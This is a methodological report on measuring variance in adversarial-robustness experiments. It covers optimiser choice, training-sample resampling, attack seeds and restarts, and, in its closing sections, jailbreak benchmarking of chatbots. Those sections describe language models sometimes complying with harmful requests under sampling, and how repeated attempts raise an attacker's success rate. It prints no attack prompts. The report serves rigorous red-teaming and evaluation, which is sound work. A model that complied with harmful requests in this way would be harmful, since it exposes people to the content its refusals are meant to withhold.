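Ma and colleagues attribute SGD's advantage to the weights that respond to parts of an image the classifier doesn't need. An image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, and fine detail corresponds to high frequencies. When they removed more than half of these patterns from the training images, accuracy on unaltered test images hardly fell. The training loss therefore depends little on the weights that respond to the unneeded frequencies, so different optimisers can leave those weights at different values.

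In a linear model, gradient descent doesn't change a weight for a frequency that never appears in the training data. Sign gradient descent, a simple substitute for Adam, does change it, because equal steps in every pixel weight usually include some movement in the unused direction. In one simulation with three frequencies, the unused weight started at 0.02. Sign gradient descent fitted the data almost as well as gradient descent, but its loss under attack was about 15% higher, which implies that the unused weight had grown to about 4.3.

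For models that fit the data perfectly, the loss under an ℓ2 attack is proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, as in the two-weight example. Ma and colleagues conclude that gradient descent always gives the more robust linear model in their setting, but this depends on their assumption that the initial weights are small. If the weights start larger, for example at (1, −2), the sign steps can shorten the unused part of the weights.

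They also tested the explanation's prediction about neural networks by adding noise at one range of frequencies at a time. Low-frequency noise hurt the models trained with all three optimisers about equally, while high-frequency noise hurt the Adam and RMSProp models more. This is better evidence for the explanation than the linear theory alone.

They then calculated a Lipschitz bound for each neural network, an upper limit on how much the network can magnify a change in its input, by multiplying the bounds of its layers. SGD has the lowest bound on all seven datasets, but the size of the gap between two optimisers' bounds is a poor predictor of the gap in their robustness. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound is 4% higher than SGD's and its accuracy under perturbation is 10 points lower, while on SVHN its bound is 34% higher and its accuracy 3.5 points lower. Between Adam and RMSProp, the optimiser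 with the lower bound is more robust on five of the seven datasets, but a match at least this good would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

### Newer comparisons with Muon

Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, treats each layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the gradient so that the update is equally strong in every direction the gradient covers. Several developers now use it to train large language models.

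In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of image classifier on ImageNet and tested them on corrupted photographs. Classifiers trained with Muon did consistently better than those trained with Adam or SGD. Muon also did better than Adam on corrupted text in language models with 124 million and 354 million parameters. They left SGD out of the language experiments because it doesn't train such models effectively. All these experiments tested out-of-distribution robustness, so they don't conflict with the 2023 experiments, in which SGD did better than Adam under attack.

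Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained classifiers on attacked CIFAR-10 images with SGD, Muon and AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Their broadest measure, union robustness, is the percentage of images on which the model withstands all three of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. On one large convolutional network, trained against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, Muon scored 37.9%, SGD 37.7% and AdamW 37.2%. On a smaller network, SGD scored 40.4%, Muon 39.3% and AdamW 36.5%.

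The tables report one value for each setting, with no spread. If scores vary as much between seeds here as in the adversarially trained classifiers at the start of this report, two single runs with the same optimiser would typically differ by about a point, and the optimisers can't be ranked from the first three scores. On the smaller network, AdamW's lower score is probably not just chance, but the order of SGD and Muon is still uncertain.

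AdamW did far worse on vision transformers, another type of image classifier. One vision transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 12% under attack with AdamW and about 30% with SGD or Muon. But the AdamW version also classified only 18% of unaltered images correctly, which suggests that the training run failed. Better settings for AdamW might have prevented this.

Yan and colleagues also proved that Muon with weight decay limits the norm of each weight matrix. Each step adds at most a fixed amount to the norm, while weight decay removes a fixed fraction of it, so the norm can't grow past the point where the two balance. In their set-up that limit was about 2,200, but the norms they measured for all three optimisers were between about 1 and 55, so the limit can't explain why Muon models are more robust than others. In the smaller network AdamW had the smallest norms and the lowest robustness,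 so smaller norms don't explain higher robustness in every case.

### Training without gradients

Replacing SGD with Adam or Muon can't show whether gradient training itself makes a model robust, because all three follow gradients. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) instead drew entire sets of weights at random, without using gradients, until some of the networks classified every training example correctly. They then compared these networks with ones trained by SGD.

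They measured clean accuracy, not robustness. Widening the network improved accuracy when they trained it with SGD but not when they drew the weights at random, so they attributed the benefit to SGD. Deepening the network lowered accuracy about equally with both methods, so they attributed the harm to the architecture.

The method works only with very small training sets. If a random network's answer to each two-class example were like a coin flip, finding one that fits 16 examples would take 65,536 draws on average. Each extra example would double that number.

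An experimenter could extend this to robustness by attacking both groups of networks, without a new training method. But a random network that fits the training data may do so by small margins, while SGD normally keeps widening the margins after the network classifies every training example correctly. The random networks might then be easier to attack simply because nobody trained them further. The distribution of the random weights is also an initialisation scheme, so the experimenter should repeat the test with another distribution.

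### What to match when swapping schemes

Models trained with different optimisers rarely differ only in robustness. They may also differ in clean accuracy, training loss or weight norm, any of which could account for the difference in robustness. Matching the models on these quantities can make the comparison clearer. But if the optimiser affects robustness by changing the weight norm, for example, matching the norm removes the effect the experimenter wanted to measure.

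Comparing the two optimisers at the same learning rate is unfair. With a gradient of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1, SGD moves a weight by 0.0001, while Adam moves it by about 0.1, because the size of Adam's step depends little on the size of the gradient. On most of the seven datasets, Ma and colleagues selected a learning rate for SGD that was hundreds of times larger than the one for Adam. It is fairer to try the same number of settings for each optimiser and choose each optimiser's setting by the same rule, much as Ruan and colleagues did.

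If that rule uses clean accuracy, the experimenter should also attack models trained at nearby learning rates, since equally accurate models may differ in robustness. If it uses robust accuracy, the choice should rely on validation images that don't appear in the final test. When Yan and colleagues tried ImageNet, SGD did best, but they thought Muon needed more tuning at that scale and drew no firm conclusion.

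The ranking can depend on the number of training steps. Yan and colleagues report results for both the checkpoint with the best ℓ∞ robustness and the last checkpoint. The table gives accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack for models trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

| Network | Checkpoint | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 (smaller) | Best | 45.8% | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| PreActResNet-18 (smaller) | Last | 41.7% | 38.6% | 43.7% |
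| WRN-34-10 (larger) | Best | 44.1% | 42.5% | 46.7% |
| WRN-34-10 (larger) | Last | 37.2% | 41.4% | 43.8% |

On the smaller network, SGD leads Muon by two points at the best checkpoint but trails it by two at the final checkpoint. On the larger network, SGD ranks second at the best checkpoint and last at the final one. The experimenter should therefore fix the stopping rule in advance, or plot robust accuracy throughout training for each optimiser.

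Two optimisers can run for the same number of steps but use different amounts of computation. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) calculates two gradients per step, and in one comparison by Yan and colleagues it took 12% longer than Muon. To test whether an optimiser produces a robust model sooner, the experimenter should match computing time and let the training loss differ.

**Training loss.** The experimenter can match the loss by saving each model when it first reaches a chosen value. The models being compared then fit the data equally well, though they may do so in different ways. In a simplified one-layer problem, Ruan and colleagues proved that Muon gives larger margins than Adam or gradient descent at any matched loss, so its advantage there doesn't come from fitting the data more closely. But an optimiser might also produce robust models because it normally stops at a higher loss,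 before the late decline in robustness, and matching the loss would remove that advantage.

**Clean accuracy.** Low clean accuracy limits robust accuracy, so a difference in robust accuracy between optimisers may only reflect a difference in clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the best SGD model had 56.0% clean accuracy and 22.2% under an ℓ∞ attack, and the best Muon model had 48.4% and 19.0%. Both kept about two-fifths of their clean accuracy, while AdamW kept less than a fifth. Muon's lower robust accuracy than SGD's is therefore roughly in line with its lower clean accuracy.

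Experimenters can compare checkpoints with equal clean accuracy, but this may mean choosing an unusually good run of one optimiser and an unfinished run of the other. It also discards any improvement that raises both clean and robust accuracy. Someone choosing an optimiser for practical use would want both scores from complete, well-tuned runs.

**Weight norm.** Suppose SGD gives 50% robust accuracy and Adam 45%, and the Adam models have larger weight norms. The experimenter retrains with Adam, limits the norms to the values SGD reached, and gets 49%. Without the limit, Adam is still five points worse than SGD. The extra run suggests that controlling the norm could recover four of those points, although the limit may also have changed training in other ways. If the experimenter reported only the matched comparison, readers would think the choice of optimiser hardly mattered.

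## Changing the training sample

Training data is a random draw, though most experimenters rarely think of it that way because they download it as a finished file. CIFAR-10 could have contained a different 50,000 images collected in the same way, and a classifier trained on those might have been more or less robust. To measure this effect, the experimenter has to replace the examples and keep everything else the same. It's easy to reshuffle the same examples or draw new ones from a different distribution instead.

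### Order, sample and distribution

Reshuffling changes only the order of the training data. New examples chosen by the same process make a new training sample. If they come from another camera or editing program, the distribution changes too, so this is a change of scheme rather than a new draw.

A new distribution can change robustness enormously even when the task stays the same. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered the CIFAR-10 images, then trained and tested classifiers on the altered versions. Their "saturation" operation moves each pixel value x, which lies between 0 (black) and 1 (white), away from mid-grey:

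new value = ½ + ½ × sign(2x − 1) × |2x − 1|^(2/p)

where p is the saturation level. Level 2 leaves the image alone, and level 1 moves pixels towards mid-grey instead. At level 16, a value of 0.45 becomes 0.125, but people can still recognise the picture.

| Saturation level | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
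| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original images) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

Robust accuracy rose by 36 points between the original images and level 16, while clean accuracy under ordinary training fell by only two points. Every version contained the same photographs with the same labels, so the choice of photographs can't explain the change. Ding and colleagues report one figure per level and no spread, but a gap this large is very unlikely to come from seeds.

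Saturation is reversible, so the best possible classifier could undo it and be equally accurate on clean images at every level. The attacker's budget, however, stayed at 8/255, or about 0.03, in the new pixel values. Moving a pixel from 0.45 to mid-grey takes a change of 0.05 in the original image and 0.375 after saturation at level 16. Some of the gain may therefore come from making the attacker's task harder. Ding and colleagues tested whether saturated images were robust only because they left the attack less room. They let it push pixels beyond black and white, and robust accuracy barely changed. They also compared versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in which the classes lay equally far apart, and robust accuracy still differed, at 89.6%, 94.9% and 98.5%.

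Brightening or darkening the images also changed robust accuracy considerably. Photographing the same kinds of objects again in different light therefore does not count as redrawing the sample here, because it also changes the distribution. Two language models pretrained on different collections of text usually differ in both distribution and sample as well.

### Four ways to redraw a sample

The experimenter can generate a completely new training set for every run if the task is synthetic, like the bracket strings described earlier, but has to reuse examples across runs if the data are a fixed collection of real examples.

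Disjoint halves share no examples, which makes them the cleanest comparison, but each model trains on only half the data. Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images was still rising with training set size when they used the whole training set, while on MNIST it levelled off by 27,000 examples. Halving CIFAR-10 therefore gives less robust models, and the measured spread between them is for training on 25,000 images. If the number of passes through the data stays the same, halving the data also roughly halves the number of training steps, from 391 to 196 per pass with batches of 128. The experimenter has to choose between equal passes and equal steps, and the choice may affect the result because accuracy under attack can peak and then fall during training.

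Random subsets of equal size can be larger, for example 45,000 of the 50,000 images. But any two such subsets share about 90% of their images, so models trained on them will differ less than models trained on independent samples.

The bootstrap draws n examples from a set of n, putting each one back before drawing the next. The chance that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% for any large n. A bootstrap sample of 50,000 images therefore contains about 31,600 distinct images, or 63%. The number of training steps stays the same, but the training data is less varied. The experimenter has to set aside validation images before resampling, or copies of one image can end up in both the training and validation sets.

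Replacing k examples with fresh ones keeps the sample at full size without repeats, and the experimenter can set the size of the change by choosing k. The fresh examples have to come from a reserve that the original run didn't use, so either every run has a smaller training set or the experimenter has to collect more data.

These methods don't all measure the same variance, even in the simplest case. Suppose a score is the average of separate contributions from n examples, each with variance σ², so that independent full-size samples give a variance of V = σ²/n. The table shows the variance measured as half the average squared difference between two runs.

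| Method | Images per run | Different images per run | Variance measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint halves | 25,000 | 25,000 | 2V |
| Random subsets of 50% | 25,000 | 25,000 | V |
| Random subsets of 90% | 45,000 | 45,000 | 0.11V |
| Bootstrap | 50,000 | about 31,600 | V |
| Replacing 5,000 images | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.1V |

Disjoint halves give the correct variance for a training set of 25,000 images, which is twice the variance for 50,000. Random 50% subsets give half the variance of disjoint halves because any two of them share about half their images. An experimenter who replaces k of the n images could multiply the measured variance by n/k, which is ten here.

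For a neural network, multiplying the variance from k replaced images to estimate the effect of replacing the whole training set can give a badly wrong answer. When Summers and Dinneen changed one weight by one bit, they got almost as much spread as when they replaced all the initial weights, and swapping a single training image may well do the same. Measuring the variance at several values of k, including 1, avoids this problem. Suppose the variance is 5 for one image, 6 for 5,000 images and 7 for 10,000. The 5 is instability, which any tiny change would trigger. The rest grows by 1 for every 5,000 images, so replacing all 50,000 would add about 10 if the trend continued. Multiplying the 5,000-image variance by ten would give 60.

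All four methods treat the examples as independent draws. If examples come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the experimenter should redraw whole groups. Otherwise, both samples will contain near-copies of the same scenes.

### Keeping the order fixed when the examples change

If the saved data order lists slots, as recommended earlier, replacing one image doesn't change when SGD visits the others. Suppose slots 1 to 4 hold a cat, a dog, a fox and an owl, and the data order is 3, 1, 4, 2. After a bee replaces the fox, SGD visits the bee, cat, owl and dog, in that order.

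Many data loaders sort files by name, which would undo this without warning. The list would become bee, cat, dog, owl, and the same order of slots would give dog, bee, owl, cat. The dog would move from last to first because a different image changed.

With disjoint halves, every slot gets a new example, but the experimenter can at least put images of the same class in matching slots so that corresponding batches contain the same mix of classes. Bouthillier and colleagues gave the data loader, the random alterations and the dataset split their own seeds, so they could change the data without reseeding the loader. For each source of randomness, they also ran five seeds five times each, and they interrupted and resumed some runs after every epoch. They found many bugs by checking that the results still matched.

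Fixing the order of slots matters less as more of the examples change. If the sample is entirely new, a fixed order of slots filled with random examples is as random as a fresh shuffle. When training passes through the data only once, the data order therefore can't have a main effect averaged over training samples, and any effect it does have is an interaction with the sample.

### The bootstrap compared with other sources

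Bouthillier and colleagues used the bootstrap on five tasks: two with images, two with text, and one that involves predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. They measured performance without any attack. For each source of randomness, they trained with 200 seeds while holding the others fixed. Bootstrapping the data produced the largest variance. The initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as the data order.

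Bouthillier and colleagues tested each model on the examples that its bootstrap sample had left out, so the procedure redrew the test set as well as the training set. On the three classification tasks, the spread was about what a limited number of test examples would produce by itself, and they attribute most of the spread to this. The result therefore doesn't show that the training sample matters at least twice as much as the initial weights.

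A rough calculation with the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Summers and Dinneen shows how much this can matter. At 90% accuracy on 10,000 test images, drawing new test images gives a variance of 90 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.09 squared percentage points. Redrawing the initial weights, with the test images fixed, gave 0.053. The initial weights would therefore look only about 60% as important as "the data" even if the training sample had no effect. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the choice of data, for training and testing together, matters more than the seeds, but it is still an open question how much of that effect comes from the training sample.

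In a robustness experiment, researchers can easily avoid the problem by attacking every model on the same test images and keeping those images out of the resampling pool. They can then use existing models to measure the effect of the test images, with no further training.

Bouthillier and colleagues also worked out what experimenters lose by averaging many runs that share the same data. If the results of any two runs have correlation ρ and variance V, the variance of the average of k runs is

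V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

With more runs the first term disappears, but the second approaches ρV. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of even a thousand runs is no more precise than the average of two independent ones. In their experiments, averaging any number of runs that differed only in their initial weights was at best about as precise as averaging two independent runs. When only the data was redrawn, this matched between two and ten independent runs. Each independent run also included a new search for good training settings, whereas the other runs shared one search. Averaging ten seeds on one training sample can therefore give a misleadingly precise estimate of how a defence would do on data of this kind.

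### Disjoint halves in adversarial training

Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, used disjoint halves to find out why adversarially trained models make so many errors on clean test images. For a given input, call the model's list of class probabilities f, the correct list y (1 for the true class and 0 for the others), and the average output over many training samples f̄. For squared error,

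average of ‖f − y‖² = ‖f̄ − y‖² + average of ‖f − f̄‖²

The term ‖f̄ − y‖² is the bias, the error of the average output. The last term is the variance, which measures how much the output changes from one training sample to another.

To estimate the variance, they split the training set in two at random, trained a network on each half, and compared the outputs f₁ and f₂:

variance ≈ ½ × ‖f₁ − f₂‖²

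Subtracting the estimated variance from the average error gives the bias. For example, suppose the two networks give the true class of an image probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and both put the rest on the same other class. The errors are then 0.08 and 0.32, so the average error is 0.20, the variance is 0.04 and the bias is 0.16. One pair gives a very noisy estimate, so they repeated the procedure with new splits and averaged over test images.

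The experiments covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet10 with a range of training perturbation sizes, meaning the largest change the attack may make to an image during training. On clean test images, the variance first rose with the perturbation size and then fell. Under a strong enough attack on the test images, the peak disappeared and the variance fell steadily as the training perturbation size grew. So a little adversarial training can make a model's predictions on clean images depend more on the training sample, while making its predictions under strong attack depend on it less.

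Robust accuracy need not vary in the same way as the predictions. An ordinarily trained network may misclassify every attacked image, whichever sample it was trained on. If one network classifies an attacked image of a cat as a dog and another classifies it as a truck, the variance of the predictions is as high as it can be, but robust accuracy is zero for both. Researchers therefore have to calculate the variance of robust accuracy from the networks' accuracy scores.

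Yu and colleagues don't report whether the two networks in a pair started from the same initial weights, so it's unclear what their variance estimate measures. If each network had its own initial weights and data order, it's the total variance from those sources and the training sample. If the networks shared both, it's the total effect of the training sample. In either case, it isn't the sample's main effect. Given how unstable training can be, two networks trained on the same half with different seeds might have differed almost as much as two trained on different halves.

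The experimenter can separate the effect of the training sample from that of the seeds by training two networks on each half, all with different seeds. They then calculate half the squared difference between the outputs of networks trained on the same half, and do the same for networks trained on different halves. If these come to 0.05 and 0.06 respectively, the training sample has a main effect of 0.01 and seeds produce the other 0.05. This method doubles the number of training runs, and it works equally well with robust accuracy in place of the outputs.

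### Weaknesses that survive a change of sample

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes could make a network misclassify almost any image. To test whether these weaknesses came from the particular images in the training set, they divided the 60,000 MNIST training images into two disjoint halves and trained three networks. Networks A and B learned from one half and had layers of different sizes. Network C learned from the other half and had the same layers as A.

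For each network, they searched for the smallest change to each test image that would make the network misclassify it, then showed the altered images to the other two networks. They repeated the test with the changes enlarged from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1. Each cell of the table gives the error rate for the smallest changes, then for the enlarged ones.

| Changes made to fool | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
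|---|---|---|---|
| A (first half) | 100% / 100% | 26.2% / 98% | 5.9% / 43% |
| B (first half, other layer sizes) | 6.3% / 96% | 100% / 100% | 5.1% / 22% |
| C (second half, same layers as A) | 8.2% / 27% | 8.2% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
| None (random noise of similar size) | 2.2% / 2.6% | 2.6% / 2.8% | 2.4% / 2.7% |

The smallest changes made for A carried over poorly to C, the network trained on the other half of the data, though they still fooled it more often than noise did. This is to be expected, because each change only just pushes the image over A's boundary, and C's boundary may lie slightly further away. When enlarged, the changes fooled C 43% of the time, although A and C shared no training images. Some weaknesses therefore don't depend on which images the sample contained.

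The sample still seems to matter a good deal. The enlarged changes worked 96–98% of the time between A and B, which shared their training data but not their architecture, and only 22–50% of the time between networks trained on different halves. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there was only one network per condition and no second network with A's layers was trained on A's half from other initial weights. Szegedy and colleagues say that adversarial examples can transfer between networks with different initial weights, but none of their tables varies the initial weights alone. A and B must have started from different weights because their layers have different sizes, so networks can share weaknesses without sharing initial weights.

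Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable mainly because their behaviour is largely linear, and that this also explains why the same altered images fool networks with different architectures and training sets. Two linear classifiers fitted to large samples from one distribution will have similar weights, so a change that lowers the correct class's score in one will usually lower it in the other.

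These results don't show how much the level of robustness varies between training samples. The closest measure in the 2013 experiment is the average size of the smallest changes that fooled each network, which was 0.062 for A, 0.059 for B and 0.058 for C. A was slightly harder to fool than C, but a new seed might have made as much difference as training on the other half of the data. The transfer rates don't measure this variation either, because two networks may have all the same weak points while one needs a much larger change to be fooled.

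An experimenter could split the data in half many times and, for each split, train a network on each half from each of two sets of initial weights. Comparing the robust accuracies of these four networks would show how much robust accuracy depends on the training sample, the initial weights and the interaction between them. Testing each network's adversarial examples on the other three would show whether networks share more weaknesses when they have the same training data or the same initial weights.

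## Measuring the attack's own randomness

The experimenter can measure the attack's randomness without training new models, by attacking one trained model repeatedly with different attack seeds. A small spread in the scores doesn't show that the attack is strong, because a weak attack can give almost the same score every time and still miss many of the model's weaknesses.

### Where an attack uses random numbers

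PGD uses random numbers only to choose the starting point of each attempt. The model and the attack's settings then determine every step, apart from rounding.

Other attacks draw random numbers throughout the search. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced one that uses the model's class scores but not its gradients. It starts by adding vertical stripes of random colours to the image. At each step it changes the colours in a randomly placed square and keeps the change only if it brings the model closer to a wrong answer. The squares shrink during the search, and the attack stops when it succeeds or reaches its query limit.

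Attacks on language models have more sources of randomness. Many attacks search for a prompt partly at random, and the target model then samples its response. Often another language model, the judge, classifies the response as harmful or not, and it may sample its verdict too. The temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable next piece of text, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often.

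### Restarts and the worst case

Each redraw of the initial weights gives a different model, so it makes sense to average the models' scores. Attack draws need different treatment because adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. If even one attempt in a hundred finds an allowed change that fools the model, the model isn't robust on that image. A weak attack therefore makes measured robust accuracy too high, as well as making it vary between draws.

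Let p_j be the chance that one attempt succeeds on input j. If attempts are independent, the input survives N of them with probability (1 − p_j)^N, so for n inputs

expected robust accuracy after N attempts = (1/n) × Σ (1 − p_j)^N

Suppose a model correctly classifies all 1,000 unaltered test images. The attack never succeeds on 600 of them, succeeds on 300 with probability 0.1 per attempt, and always succeeds on the other 100. One attempt per image leaves an average of 600 + 300 × 0.9 = 870 images correctly classified, or 87%.

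| Attempts per image | Expected robust accuracy | SD between evaluations (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 70.5% | 0.83 |
| 30 | 61.3% | 0.35 |
| 100 | 60.0% | 0.01 |

The standard deviation comes entirely from the 300 uncertain images. With one attempt each, the number that survive has a variance of 300 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 27, so the standard deviation is 5.2 images, or about 0.5 points. Repeating the single-attempt evaluation with several seeds would give very stable scores, all about 27 points too high. With ten attempts the score is much closer to the truth but varies more, so stability across attack seeds is not evidence that an attack is strong.

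Averaging the scores of ten single-attempt evaluations doesn't help, because the average is still about 87%, with a standard error of only 0.16 points. If the experimenter instead counts an image as robust only when it survived all ten attempts, the same runs give about 70.5%.

The number of attempts can also change which model looks better. Suppose an attack on a second model always succeeds on 300 images and never succeeds on the other 700. This model scores 70% however many attempts the attacker makes. It's 17 points behind the first model after one attempt, about level after ten and 10 points ahead after a hundred.

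A weak attack can distort the measured effect of the training seeds in the same way. Suppose several training runs produce models that match the first model above, except that the attack's chance of success per attempt on the 300 uncertain images ranges from 0.05 to 0.15. After one attempt, their scores range from 88.5% down to 85.5%, and after a hundred they are all within 0.2 points of 60%. The three-point spread after one attempt reflects real differences in how hard the weaknesses are to find, even though every model has the same number of vulnerable images.

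### Repeated attacks on image classifiers

Croce and colleagues score the models on their public leaderboard with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on. Three of the attacks use gradients, and the fourth is Square Attack. In 2021 they repeated the evaluation with four seeds on each of four models. Andriushchenko and colleagues had earlier run Square Attack alone, with ten seeds and no restarts, on a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist attacks.

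| Attack | Test images | Kind of change | Mean robust accuracy | SD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 62.82% | 0.016 |
| AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 78.80% | 0.000 |
| AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 28.84% | 0.018 |
| AutoAttack | ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 25.31% | 0.010 |
| Square Attack | MNIST | ℓ∞ | 87.0% | 0.1 |
| Square Attack | MNIST | ℓ2 | 16.0% | 1.4 |

AutoAttack's scores hardly vary. The ImageNet test used 5,000 images, so four runs would have a standard deviation of 0.010 if three gave the same score and the fourth differed by one image.

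Even spreads this small don't rule out a large bias. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images have adversarial examples, but the attack has only a 1 in 400 chance of finding one for each image in a given run. It would succeed on about 2.5 images per run, with a standard deviation of 1.6 images, or 0.016 points. That standard deviation matches the first row of the table, but the true robust accuracy would be 10 points lower than reported.

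Trying other attacks gives better evidence that AutoAttack is strong. For the three leading CIFAR-10 models on the 2021 leaderboard, adding another attack to the evaluation lowered robust accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points.

Square Attack's results varied much more under ℓ2 changes than under ℓ∞ changes on the same network. If images fail independently and 16% survive on average, the standard deviation for 1,000 images is at most 1.2 points, and it is that high only if every image has the same 16% chance of surviving. The observed 1.4 points is consistent with this limit because it comes from only ten runs. If every image did have the same chance, a second restart would cut robust accuracy from 16% to about 3%. But the images may instead have shared some random draws, which would make them fail together and increase the spread. Seeding the attack by test input, as recommended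 earlier, would prevent this.

Andriushchenko and colleagues judged their results stable because the spread was much smaller than the gaps between their attack and its competitors. The small spread is a good reason to trust the ranking of the attacks, but it doesn't show that 16% is close to the network's true robustness. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, their attack failed on 0.0% of images under ℓ∞ changes and 0.6% under ℓ2 changes, with standard deviations of 0.0 and 0.1 points. The attack succeeded on almost every image, so there was little room for bias.

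Changing the attack can affect the result far more than redrawing its random numbers. *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues) switched parts of AutoAttack on and off, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and one fixed seed. On three robust models, replacing fixed starting points with random ones changed the final result by about 0.1 points at most. On one of these models, adding a second gradient attack with a different loss lowered the share of images still classified correctly from 71.4% to 67.8%.

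The fourth model relied on obfuscated gradients, a defence that misleads gradient attacks without removing the underlying weaknesses. With fixed starting points, 24.4% of images survived the three gradient attacks. Random starting points lowered this to 23.3%, and adding Square Attack lowered it to 13.7%. An attack may almost never succeed on an image that another attack breaks easily, and restarting it more times would then help little.

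### Models that are random themselves

Some defences add randomness to the model, for example by altering the input randomly each time. Such a model may classify the same attacked image differently on each try, so an attack that succeeds once may fail the next time, which can't happen with a deterministic classifier. Croce and colleagues excluded these models from their leaderboard partly because robust accuracy is defined differently for them.

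The experimenter has to average over the model's randomness both when searching for the altered image and when testing it. During the search, the gradient from a single draw of that randomness may help only for that draw. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends building each adversarial example over several draws so that it still works on a new one. It also recommends fixing the randomness to one draw and attacking again as a check. If the attack still fails, it probably isn't working properly, and its failure shouldn't count as evidence that the defence is robust.

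Chance during the test can make a randomised model look less robust than it is. If an attack tries 100 altered versions of an image and each has a 2% chance of fooling the model, there is an 87% chance that at least one will succeed. But that version will still fail 98% of the time when the experimenter submits it again. The experimenter should therefore save the altered image and test it on many fresh draws of the model's randomness.

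The result also depends on how many times a real attacker could try. If an altered image fools the model on 30% of submissions, the model withstands one submission 70% of the time but all ten of ten submissions only 3%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to repeated attempts, and that defences often don't need it to stay robust.

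### Sampled responses from language models

Most chatbots sample their responses, so they are random models in this sense. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. He used five sampling seeds at each temperature, and a judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose label varied across the five seeds.

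| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

These figures depend on the number of seeds. If a model complies with a request 2% of the time and otherwise refuses, five responses have about a 10% chance of including both outcomes, and a hundred responses have an 87% chance. Larsen's percentages would therefore rise with more seeds, and readers can't compare them with figures from a study that used a different number.

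He also measured how often the label of a single response matched the majority label of all five. For Llama 3.1 8B, they matched for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. These figures are slightly inflated because each response is also one of the five that decide the majority. A majority label may also be the wrong target for a safety test. If a model complies once and refuses four times, the majority label is a refusal, but an attacker who asks five times gets the harmful answer.

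The complement of the restart formula, 1 − (1 − p)^K, gives the chance of at least one success in K responses, where p is the chance of success per response. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a 1% chance of success per response becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success after 90 responses, even though the attack is no better. They add that this may not hold for attacks that adapt to earlier responses, because the attempts are not independent.

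The average success rate of a single response isn't enough to predict the result of repeated attempts. If every request has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, the attacker succeeds on about 65% of requests within ten attempts. If a tenth of the requests always succeed and the others never do, the success rate is 10% after one attempt and still 10% after ten. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026) tested 100 harmful requests and found that raising the temperature hardly changed the average success rate of a single response, except at the highest settings, but made the chance of success vary much more from request to request.

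They argue that papers often compare one attack's single-attempt rate with another's best-of-many rate. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. Confidence intervals can't fix this, because the two rates measure different quantities.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which the ranking of two attacks reversed. One attack led the other by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 responses per request and the other got only one. When both could use at most five, it trailed by 50 points. The new settings also cut that attack's separate searches from five to one, so the experiment can't show how much of the reversal came from the number of responses alone.

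### Errors and noise in the judge

Any weakness that an attack finds in a deterministic image classifier is real. With language models, however, a judge can mislabel a harmless response as harmful, so random draws of the attack can make the model look less robust than it is. This problem grows with the number of responses.

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, unchanged, 100 times each. In their main benchmark, which used one response per request, no judge had found a success. With 100 responses, keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, found at least one for every request. A language model that scored the responses' content found at least one for half of the requests.

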